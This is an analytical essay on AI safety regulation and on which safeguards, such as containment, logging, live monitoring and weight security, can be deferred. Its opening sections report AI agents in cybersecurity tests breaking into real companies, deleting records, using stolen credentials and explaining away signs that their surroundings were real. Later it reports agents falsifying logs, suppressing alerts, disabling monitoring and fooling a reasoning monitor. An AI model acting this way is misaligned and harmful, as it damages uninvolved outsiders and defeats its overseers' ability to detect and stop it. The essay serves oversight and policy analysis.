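OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed in its first search.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open and neither company had noticed, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

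- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of data, and Anthropic later reported that it had also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.
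- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

| Stage | First three cases | Fourth case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2026 at the earliest | January 2026 |
| Detection | 24 July | August |
| Containment | Cybersecurity tests stopped on 23 July | Found after that stop |
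| Fix | New checks in place by 31 August | Same checks |

Anthropic tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July but had not reached one of them by the time it published. The other two had not detected the break-ins and might never have learned of them without the review.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it revised that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now considers the behaviour misaligned, because the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the exercise recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any model had tried to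 hide its actions or worked with other agents.

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, although better behaviour by the agents would have limited the harm. Testing an internet connection takes little effort, so there seems to be no reason to defer it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and tell the model what it may not touch. It also asks them to monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests and has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect.

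Other developers had similar problems. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

### How quickly harm outran repair

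A remediation plan makes sense only if the problem is likely to be fixed before it causes harm, and in these cases the harm came much sooner.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious package stays online | About 1 hour |
| OpenAI's agents regain internet access, then first extract secrets from Hugging Face | About 3 days |
| First to last action in the Hugging Face intrusion | About 4.5 days |
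| OpenAI's agents regain internet access, then trigger the alert that stops the tests | About 11.5 days |
| Anthropic stops its tests, then reports new checks in place | 39 days |
| A US defence contractor's remediation period | 180 days |

The 180 days a contractor gets is about 40 times as long as the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted. The 10 days an airline gets to fix a category C fault would also have been too long. The closest match among the older deadlines is the two hours a nuclear plant has when both of its emergency generators are out.

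Most runs with a gap in containment did no damage, which is the best argument for tolerating a short delay. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But developers run these tests many thousands of times, and at that break-in rate, 10,000 runs would have about a 35 per cent chance of producing at least one. The true chance is probably somewhat lower, because four of the six runs attacked the same company and so were not independent, but it is still far too high when the risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to the test.

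OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped the affected tests while they worked on repairs. They treated containment as a requirement to be met before testing could continue, though only after it had failed. The pauses delayed research by some weeks, including safety research, since these tests help developers decide which safeguards a model needs.

Isolation can't always be a precondition for testing, because some tests need internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it had deliberately been given internet access. In such tests, live monitoring has to provide much of the protection that containment otherwise would, so the case for requiring monitoring in advance is stronger.

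### Which parts of monitoring can come later

"Monitoring" covers several jobs, and a developer can make up for the absence of some of them more easily than others.

| Part | If it is missing during a test | Can it come later? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Nobody can fully reconstruct what happened | No |
| Ability to stop a run | Harm continues after staff notice it | No |
| Live detection | Staff may find the harm in the logs, but too late to prevent it | Not for agents with tools |
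| Improvement of detectors | Some bad behaviour gets through | Yes, on a schedule |

Logging has to come first because unrecorded events can't be recovered later. Anthropic was able to find a January break-in about seven months later only because it had kept the transcripts. It then searched about 481 million of them and found no other case of similar severity. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to establish which safeguards were active and how an agent's reasoning developed during an incident. Investigators can't do this if the developer didn't record that information at the time.

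The logs also have to be out of the agents' reach. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, because they expected the scorer to read them. METR's datasets also missed a small fraction of the activity. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

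Stopping a run depends on people as well as software, so somebody with the authority to end a test has to be on duty, including at weekends. The heaviest days of the Hugging Face attack, 11 and 12 July, were a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

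Live detection is a more difficult requirement, because no detector catches everything. Anthropic replayed its incidents to see which of its monitors would have caught them. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but monitors that review a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case, which concerned Anthropic most. The model had written so often that its surroundings were simulated that the monitor treated this as true. Success in such replays is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer already knows what the monitor has to find.

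Detectors mostly improve through use, so no developer could satisfy a rule that required complete monitoring before any test. OpenAI learned what to look for partly by studying the July attack. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Developers cannot build a detector for every unforeseen failure, and a developer that ran no tests would learn about those failures from its customers.

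That is a good objection to requiring perfect detection, but a much weaker one to requiring some detection. Suppose containment fails in 1 per cent of tests and a monitor misses 40 per cent of the escapes. If these failures are unrelated, 0.4 per cent of tests end in an undetected escape. The benefit is smaller if the models that are best at escaping are also best at fooling monitors, which seems likely.

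The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A detector that was good enough for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next, so developers should have to retest it before giving each new model tools.

Developers can test containment and monitoring without first releasing a model. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model try to escape before the real evaluation begins, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. If the model gets out and the monitor doesn't detect it, the testers have found faults in both the sandbox and the monitor before either could lead to harm outside the test. They can then improve the monitor and try again with a few agents before they launch thousands.

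## What AI laws and bills let developers fix later

Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, require developers to provide documents: a safety framework, a report at release, and notice of serious incidents. They mostly don't specify which safeguards must be working before a developer runs or releases a model. The European Union goes further by having developers promise not to proceed until they judge a model's risks acceptable, but it too lets some safeguards come later.

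### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. Companies can follow the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

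Before a signatory places a model on the EU market, it has to:

- Finalise its safety framework, at least two weeks in advance.
- Identify and analyse the model's risks, using capability evaluations and usually independent outside evaluators.
- Decide whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error.
- Add safeguards and repeat the assessment if any risk is not acceptable.

The signatory may develop, sell or use the model, even internally, only if it judges the risks acceptable. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself, but it must use measurable capability levels for the main risks and justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Unless the AI Office objects, the condition is only as strict as the company's own framework.

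The code excuses a company from outside testing if it searched early and still couldn't find qualified evaluators. The company must then count the lack of outside evaluators as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, which should make a release harder to justify.

A company normally gives the AI Office its full report on a model by the day the model goes on the market, but the code allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must still provide an interim report without delay, explaining why it judged the risks acceptable. This is sensible because the company can't launch first and work out its reasons afterwards. Google took 16 business days after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish the first model card for it. The code did not exist then, and it mainly requires reports to the AI Office, so the public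 may see only a summary.

The terms for protecting model weights are looser. Each company sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups of about ten professionals with a budget of up to €1 million, which is close to RAND's level 3. The code covers insiders more broadly than the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic narrowed in May 2025. Anthropic has signed the code, so it presumably needs more protection against its own staff than ASL-3 requires.

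However, the code lets companies introduce the required security controls, including sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself to outside systems, in stages as the model's capabilities grow. This works if each control is in place before the model gains the capability that makes it necessary. But the code gives no timetable, and a company that underestimates its next model could add the controls too late.

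The code also provides for remediation plans. A company reviews at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, and if it sees a risk of falling short in future, it must write a plan. The code doesn't limit what the plan can cover or set a deadline for carrying it out.

The code does set a deadline for some models that skipped part of the process because they were about as safe as an older model. If the older model stops being a valid comparison, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, about as long as a defence contractor gets. The code doesn't automatically require the company to take the model off the market in the meantime.

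### A year without enforcement

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, only about three weeks before the duties began. It said it would treat signatories that had not implemented everything immediately as acting in good faith and would help them comply. In effect, signatories could defer almost any item for up to a year without a formal remediation plan or a substitute.

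The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the cybersecurity measures as an example of what might take time. This is realistic, because a company can't build strong protection for its weights in three weeks. But a later repair can't undo the theft of those weights. The Commission could have asked for compensating measures during the extra time, such as keeping the weights on fewer machines and letting fewer employees use them.

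Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This longer delay is probably less risky, because newer models have overtaken most of the ones it covers.

The European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still says it prefers to check compliance through technical discussions with companies, so a company that falls short will probably get an informal chance to fix the problem before being fined.

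The EU has also deferred other duties for every company at once. The AI Act's main requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

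The main argument for the postponement was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. That is a fair reason to wait, but every company got the extra 16 months, whether or not it was ready, and none had to provide interim safeguards in return. The White House budget office similarly reset deadlines for federal agencies in 2025.

### State laws in California, New York, Illinois and Texas

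California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has influenced most later US proposals. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that developers must publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. The report covers the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

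SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Its framework has to describe how it protects unreleased weights, for example, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. Because the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, a cautious company has a reason to promise little. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that can't meet one of its own requirements on time can therefore rewrite it, and may not need a deferral.

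New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also rely mainly on a framework that the developer writes, publishes and follows. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was stricter and would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the Act closer to California's SB 53, including by requiring a report at release. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives 15 days.

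The ban would have been a hard gate on the model itself, which SB 53 lacks. But a developer could not easily have known what a court would consider unreasonable, which is a common problem with gates that depend on a broad judgement about risk.

Requiring a framework in advance puts a fairly light burden on developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53, which suggests that one document could satisfy much of both. But a developer can publish a good framework before it has built the safeguards the framework describes.

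Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a few intentional practices, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or crime. The attorney general must notify a company of a violation and give it a 60-day cure period before suing. The company avoids the lawsuit if it fixes the violation in that time, changes its policies to prevent a repeat, and sends a written statement with evidence.

The 60-day cure period starts with the notice, no matter how long the violation has already lasted. It also seems odd to offer one for intentional violations, because a company that set out to do something harmful doesn't need time to learn that it was wrong. A cure period makes more sense when the company disputes the alleged intent.

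Texas recognises that some violations can't be cured. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it doesn't. Both penalties are small for a frontier developer, but the distinction is useful.

### What the FRONTIER Act would let developers defer

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the leading federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. He had worked with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June 2026 according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*

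The bill's clearest precondition for developing, releasing or operating a frontier model is administrative. A large developer would first have to register its owners and contacts with the Commerce Department and pay a fee. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

A developer would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It could delay publication if it releases the model confidentially for security reasons, but it would still have to give the Commerce Department the report by the time of release. Someone outside the company could then read the risk assessment while the public waits.

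Safeguards get more flexible treatment. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent evaluator, which reports at least every six months. The evaluator judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If the evaluator finds a weakness and recommends a repair:

- The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do.
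- The evaluator then has seven days to say whether those actions are adequate.
- The developer has to report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

This is a remediation plan with an outside reviewer, which neither Anthropic's roadmap nor the EU code provides. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing the repair. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day for not sending in its description, but no specific penalty for making slow progress on the repair it describes. The Commerce Department could add one through regulations, or it could order another assessment.

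Trahan has since revised the bill. On 19 November 2026, she published a summary and said the full text would follow, according to her announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The revision adds corrective orders, which would let the government require a developer to fix a problem. These orders could fill the gap between an evaluator's recommendation and an emergency shutdown if each one sets a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

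The original bill would also postpone many of its requirements. Large developers would not need a framework until a year after the bill became law. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and developers would not have to hire a licensed evaluator until at least a year after the first licence was issued. Licensed evaluators might therefore not begin work for 18 months or more. However, large developers would have to hire an outside auditor within a year to check that they follow their own frameworks.

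The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. This part of the bill has no delayed start, so California might have to stop enforcing its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one begins. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state requirement in force until its federal replacement applies.

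The table compares the main deferrals in the three laws or codes already in effect and in the original FRONTIER Act.

| Design choice | EU code | California's SB 53 | Texas's AI law | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which items may wait | The full model report and some security controls | Any safeguard the framework doesn't promise yet | The repair of a violation | Repairs an evaluator recommends |
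| For how long | 15 business days for the report, no fixed limit for security | No limit | 60 days from notice | 14 days for a plan, no limit for the repair |
| Substitute meanwhile | An interim report | None required | None required | None required |
| Who checks the fix | The developer and the AI Office | Mostly the developer | The attorney general, from the company's evidence | A licensed evaluator |
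| What happens if the date passes | A possible fine | No date to miss | A possible lawsuit | A penalty for a late plan |

### An imminent risk, day by day

The FRONTIER Act has a separate emergency procedure under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

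Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards have failed and that the model is giving users real help with a biological weapon. The table shows one way the case could proceed if the developer contests the order and waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

| Day | Event | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator concludes that the risk is imminent | None |
| 3 | The evaluator refers the case to the Secretary | 72 hours |
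| 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and the model goes offline | No deadline for acting on the referral |
| 15 | The developer requests a hearing | 10 days after the order |
| 45 | The Secretary decides the case after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| 48 | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses on day 50, after 45 days |
| 138 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days |

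The bill's default procedure is riskier than this. Before issuing the provisional order, the Secretary is supposed to notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill doesn't specify how long the developer has, and the model can stay online throughout. The Secretary may skip this step by explaining in writing that the risk is too imminent. That should often be possible, since every order in this part of the bill requires an imminent risk, but an official worried about a lawsuit might give notice anyway.

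If the Secretary skips the notice, the developer gets its opportunity to cure while the model is offline. It can then ask the Secretary, who must answer within 14 days, to lift the order. This sequence seems better for an emergency because the developer still gets time to fix the problem, but the public isn't exposed to it in the meantime.

A hearing within 30 days is also much faster than the two years Covis waited for its hearing on Makena. But the government could run out of time, because the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the developer's case and while the provisional order is still in effect. If he decided on day 51 in this example, the provisional order would already have lapsed. He could not issue another on the same facts, so the model could go back online.

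Congress could fix this by keeping the provisional order in force until the Secretary decides, perhaps with an overall limit of 90 days. Developers would reasonably object that the government could then prolong the order by working slowly, especially since the bill generally bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one. But the limit would cap the delay, and the harm would be irreversible if the model returned too early and someone used it to make a weapon.

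The emergency power would also not cover many serious incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. But an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might not justify an emergency order unless officials could show that something much worse was about to happen. A corrective order would be more useful there.

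### Other federal proposals

The executive branch has so far relied on voluntary measures. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The government has not published the framework for these reviews. Since they are voluntary, a developer can put one off indefinitely without needing a deferral.

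Another proposal would require frontier models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the proposal and concludes that CAISI's capacity to keep up would limit the requirement's strength.

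The plan has the same weakness as the FRONTIER Act's hearing, because the developer benefits if the government is late. A defence contractor, by contrast, loses its conditional status if it doesn't complete its closeout in time, even if the assessor caused the delay. That can be unfair to the contractor, but it doesn't leave the gap open by default. With roughly five frontier developers, the government could probably afford enough testers to make such delays rare.

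Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Going to court first better protects the developer from a mistaken order, but the public bears the risk while the judge considers the evidence. Anthropic's draft also wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence.

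Other members of Congress want to require particular safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, and an emergency order is of little use if they can't carry it out. This requirement is closer to a hard gate on a safeguard than anything in SB 53.

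The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to make clear that Homeland Security could still act.

Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the bill after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's July text requires a framework to cover model weight security and incident response, but its list of required topics does not include containing models during tests.

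### Whether developers should get time to cure

Cure periods and corrective orders protect developers from officials' mistakes. An emergency order could take a company's main product offline because of a forecast that experts dispute. Even with the stronger of the two tests in the earlier example, 29 per cent of the models that failed were safe. A developer with a chance to respond could show that the evaluator had misread a result, or fix a small fault in a day without interrupting service to its customers.

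Uncertain standards strengthen this argument. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two careful evaluators could easily disagree about the answer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US states and other countries still differ on key definitions. It seems unfair to punish a company for failing a test that nobody could have explained to it in advance. Evaluators might also hesitate to report a problem if they knew a shutdown would automatically follow.

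The objection is that harm can occur before the procedure is finished. If a fault has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the chance of a catastrophe before the order on day 5 in the FRONTIER Act example is about 5 per cent. Over a 60-day cure period like the one in Texas, it is about 45 per cent. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over in less than five days, so even a one-week cure period would have been too long.

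Cure periods also weaken the incentive to look for faults. If the period starts only when the government sends a notice, a company that never checks its safeguards gets as much time to fix them as one that checks every week, and it saves the cost of checking until somebody catches it. A law could reduce this problem by giving developers time to cure only the faults they find and report themselves.

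Uncertainty about standards is a weak argument for giving a developer extra time when the requirement is specific. A developer knows whether it keeps logs, whether a test environment has an internet connection, and whether someone on duty can stop a run, and it doesn't need a hearing to learn that these things matter. It has a much better case for extra time when an evaluator says that its framework leaves too little margin for error.

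Corrective orders suit that second kind of problem, provided the model is reasonably safe to run during the repair. Officials may prefer them even when it isn't, because ordering a repair causes less trouble than ordering a shutdown. The NRC had drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse before it settled for a later inspection. A corrective order should therefore state why the model can keep running during the repair and suspend it automatically if the developer misses the deadline.

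## Sorting AI safety requirements into those that can wait and those that cannot

A legislature has to decide which faults qualify for extra repair time before it decides how long a developer gets to fix them. Existing regimes differ widely on which faults qualify, and also on what happens when a repair is late.

| Regime | Which items may wait | For how long | Substitute meanwhile | Who checks the fix | If the date passes |
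|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors (CMMC) | Minor items, 22 at most | 180 days | None required | The firm or an outside assessor | Conditional status expires |
| Aircraft | Items on an approved list | Often 3, 10 or 120 days | Often flight limits or extra checks | The airline, overseen by the FAA | Aircraft is grounded |
| Nuclear plants | Mostly backup equipment | Usually hours or days | The remaining equipment, with extra checks | The operator, overseen by the NRC | Reactor shuts down |
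| Accelerated drug approval | Proof that patients benefit | An agreed date, often years away | A surrogate endpoint | The FDA | Drug stays on sale until someone withdraws it |
| Federal agencies' AI | Seven practices, for existing systems | 365 days | None required | The agency | Agency should stop the system or waive the practice |
| Anthropic's roadmap | Any goal Anthropic chooses | Dates Anthropic can change | Existing ASL-3 protections | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic discloses the failure |
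| EU code of practice | The full report and some security controls | 15 business days for the report, no fixed limit for security | An interim report | The developer and the AI Office | A possible fine |

Aircraft and nuclear plants have the strictest terms. Permission to operate ends by default when the repair time runs out, and somebody has usually worked out in advance how to run safely with the part broken. Under accelerated approval, a drug stays on sale by default, and Makena was sold for four years after its confirmatory trial failed.

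This doesn't prove that strict terms cause quick repairs. A mechanic can often replace a faulty part overnight, while a trial with 1,708 women takes years under any rule. Looser terms have also had some success, since Anthropic met most of its roadmap goals close to their target dates. But looser terms offer no good way to deal with an organisation that doesn't comply.

### When to require approval first

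Economists have studied a similar choice. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, ask when a regulator should block an activity in advance and when it should allow it, observe the results and reverse it if necessary. They assume that nobody knows whether the activity is good for society until a firm tries it, and that undoing it later is costly. They conclude that the regulator should block it in advance only if it does more harm than good on average and is expensive enough to undo.

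Suppose an activity has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 10 to society in its first year and a 60 per cent chance of costing society 10. Whatever happens in the first year counts five times as much afterwards if the activity continues. On average it loses 2 in the first year. If the regulator allows it and reverses it when it turns out badly, the expected value is:

−2 + (0.4 × 50) − (0.6 × cost of reversal) = 18 − (0.6 × cost of reversal)

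The regulator should therefore allow the activity if reversing it costs less than 30, even though it is probably harmful, because a trial would show whether it actually is. If reversing it costs more than 30, the regulator should block it.

That is a fairly strong argument for letting developers try things that are easy to stop. It fails for stolen weights, because nobody can recall them. The analysis also depends on the regulator finding out whether the activity was harmful, which may not happen after a secret theft.

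Firms can also make reversal harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which made a break-up more expensive when it began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after buying the company. An AI developer could do this unintentionally, since customers who build products on a model will object to losing it.

### Five tests for a hard gate

The cases suggest five questions to ask about any requirement that a developer wants to defer:

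1. Can a later fix undo the harm? The FDA can stop further harm from a bad drug by withdrawing it, but a developer can't retrieve its weights from a thief.
2. Can harm come faster than the fix? The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, and OpenAI was still building some of its remedies six weeks later.
3. Is there a working substitute meanwhile? A nuclear plant with one broken generator usually has another, and the operator must check that it doesn't have the same fault.
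4. Does the item reveal whether the other items matter? Without a security plan, an assessor can't reliably score a defence contractor's other controls. Without an inspection, nobody knew that Davis-Besse's reactor lid was badly corroded.
5. Can an outsider check that it is met? Testing whether a computer can reach the internet is easy. Checking that a model's risks are "acceptable" is much harder.

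A developer should not defer a safety requirement if failing to meet it could cause largely irreversible harm before the fix is in place, and nothing else would adequately prevent that harm. It also should not defer a requirement it needs in order to find out which other safeguards a model requires, or whether they work, unless it already has the safeguards it would need if the result were bad.

Whether an outsider can check a requirement mostly affects how to write the gate. If no outsider can, the developer will in practice decide for itself whether it has passed, so the rule should require something easier to observe. For example, "Keep agents contained" could become "an outside tester tried to break containment and failed".

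### What a deferral costs

A simple calculation helps when the tests point in different directions:

Expected cost of deferral = monthly chance of harm × months the fix actually takes × loss × share of the loss that a later fix can't undo

The alternative is to hold the model back until the developer meets the requirement, but society then loses whatever the model would have contributed in that time. The table shows two cases with illustrative numbers, assuming that the delay costs $0.8 billion a month.

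| | Weak protection of weights | Late public report |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of harm | 1% | 2% |
| Loss if it happens | $50 billion | $20 million |
| Share a later fix can't undo | 90% | 25% |
| Cost of deferral if the fix takes 6 months | $2.7 billion | $0.6 million |
| Cost of deferral if the fix takes 18 months | $8.1 billion | $1.8 million |
| Cost of waiting instead | $4.8 billion (6 months) | $0.8 billion (1 month) |

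If the developer fixes its weight security in six months as planned, deferral leads to smaller losses than waiting. If the fix takes 18 months, the losses from deferral triple and waiting would have been better. The two options lead to equal losses if the fix takes just under 11 months. For the public report, deferral leads to far smaller losses than waiting, even if the report is 18 months late.

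The result of this comparison depends on why the security work runs late. The comparison assumes that the developer would have finished the work in six months if it had been required to do so before proceeding. That is plausible if the work slips because the developer has moved on to more profitable things. If the work turns out to be harder than expected, waiting would also take 18 months and cost $14.4 billion, and deferral would still be cheaper.

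The numbers could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a theft causes an average loss of $5 billion, deferral is better even at 18 months. If it causes a loss of $1 trillion, deferring for only six months costs $54 billion, and a gate is clearly the better choice.

A developer shouldn't do this calculation alone, because much of the burden of waiting falls on the developer, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Making developers pay for the harm they cause could in principle correct this. But *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for government approval of frontier models, says liability would probably not be enough. Negligence is hard to prove when nobody understands the models well, and damages for the largest harms would bankrupt the company that owed them.

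A regulator also cannot simply ask the developer for the numbers. According to *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the firms best placed to learn about a technology's dangers often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. FirstEnergy's misleading evidence about Davis-Besse is an extreme example.

### What regulators lost by waiting for the thrifts

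Letting firms operate below a safety standard, which economists call forbearance, can be expensive, as it was with American savings and loan institutions, or thrifts. At the end of 1979, 996 of the 4,038 federally insured thrifts failed the minimum capital standard, meaning they had too little of their own money to absorb losses. Regulators let most of them keep operating.

*Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) compared what prompt action on these thrifts would have cost with what the government later paid or expected to pay. The later cost was more than double, even after adjusting for inflation and the time value of money.

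They suggest that regulators waited because their political and personal interests differed from those of taxpayers, because they hoped falling interest rates would rescue the industry, and because the insurance fund couldn't afford to close so many firms. Interest rates did fall after 1982, but most of the weak thrifts didn't recover. In one group of 222 that were insolvent at the end of that year, only 65 were solvent again by September 1986.

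The thrifts' owners kept the gains if their firms recovered, while taxpayers covered the losses if they didn't. Similarly, an AI developer with an open deferral keeps the profit from an earlier launch if nothing goes wrong, but others bear much of the damage if something does.

Forbearance isn't always this costly. A paper in *History of the Eighties*, the proceedings of a symposium on that decade's banking crisis, found that a requirement to close the weakest banks early would have saved little compared with the total cost of the failures. In most cases, supervisors had already restricted troubled banks before such a law would have required it.

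### Which measures go where

Here is how the tests apply to the main AI safety measures. Some answers depend on the model, so "partly" includes a wide range of cases.

| Measure | Can a fix undo the harm? | Can harm come first? | Working substitute? | Reveals whether other items matter? | Can an outsider check? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that set the safeguard level | No | Yes | Safeguards for the worst plausible result | Yes | Partly | Gate, unless those safeguards are in place |
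| Weight security against criminals and insiders | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Gate |
| Weight security against states | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Deferrable with a substitute and an expiry date, except for the most dangerous models |
| Containment | Often not | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Gate |
| Logging and the ability to stop | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Gate |
| Live detection | Often not | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Gate for agents with tools |
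| Incident reporting process | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Gate |
| External review | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Deferrable with a substitute and an expiry date |
| Full public report | Mostly | Rarely | A short summary | Partly | Yes | Freely deferrable |

Capability tests cannot be deferred, except in cases like Claude Opus 4, because they determine how strong the other safeguards must be. Developers would object when safeguards for the worst plausible result don't exist yet, since they would have to stop over a danger that is only possible. That is a real drawback, but the alternative is to assume that an untested model is safe.

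Weight security is probably the most disputed case. Developers would say that protecting weights from theft by states could take years, and that making it a precondition would leave them waiting while their rivals continued. Their critics would reply that theft by a state is just as irreversible as theft by a criminal gang, and probably more damaging.

The critics are right on the tests alone. The argument for deferral rests on the harm of a very long wait, and it gets weaker if the work falls behind schedule. Deferral is reasonable only if the developer keeps fewer copies of the weights, lets fewer employees use them, and stops further training if the deadline is missed. If a stolen copy could help someone kill very large numbers of people, the requirement should not be deferred, even if the wait is long.

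Requiring containment up front should be less controversial, because containment is fairly easy to test and a failure can hurt outsiders within days. Researchers whose tests need internet access would object. Before starting a run, they should instead be required to have live detection and a person ready to stop it.

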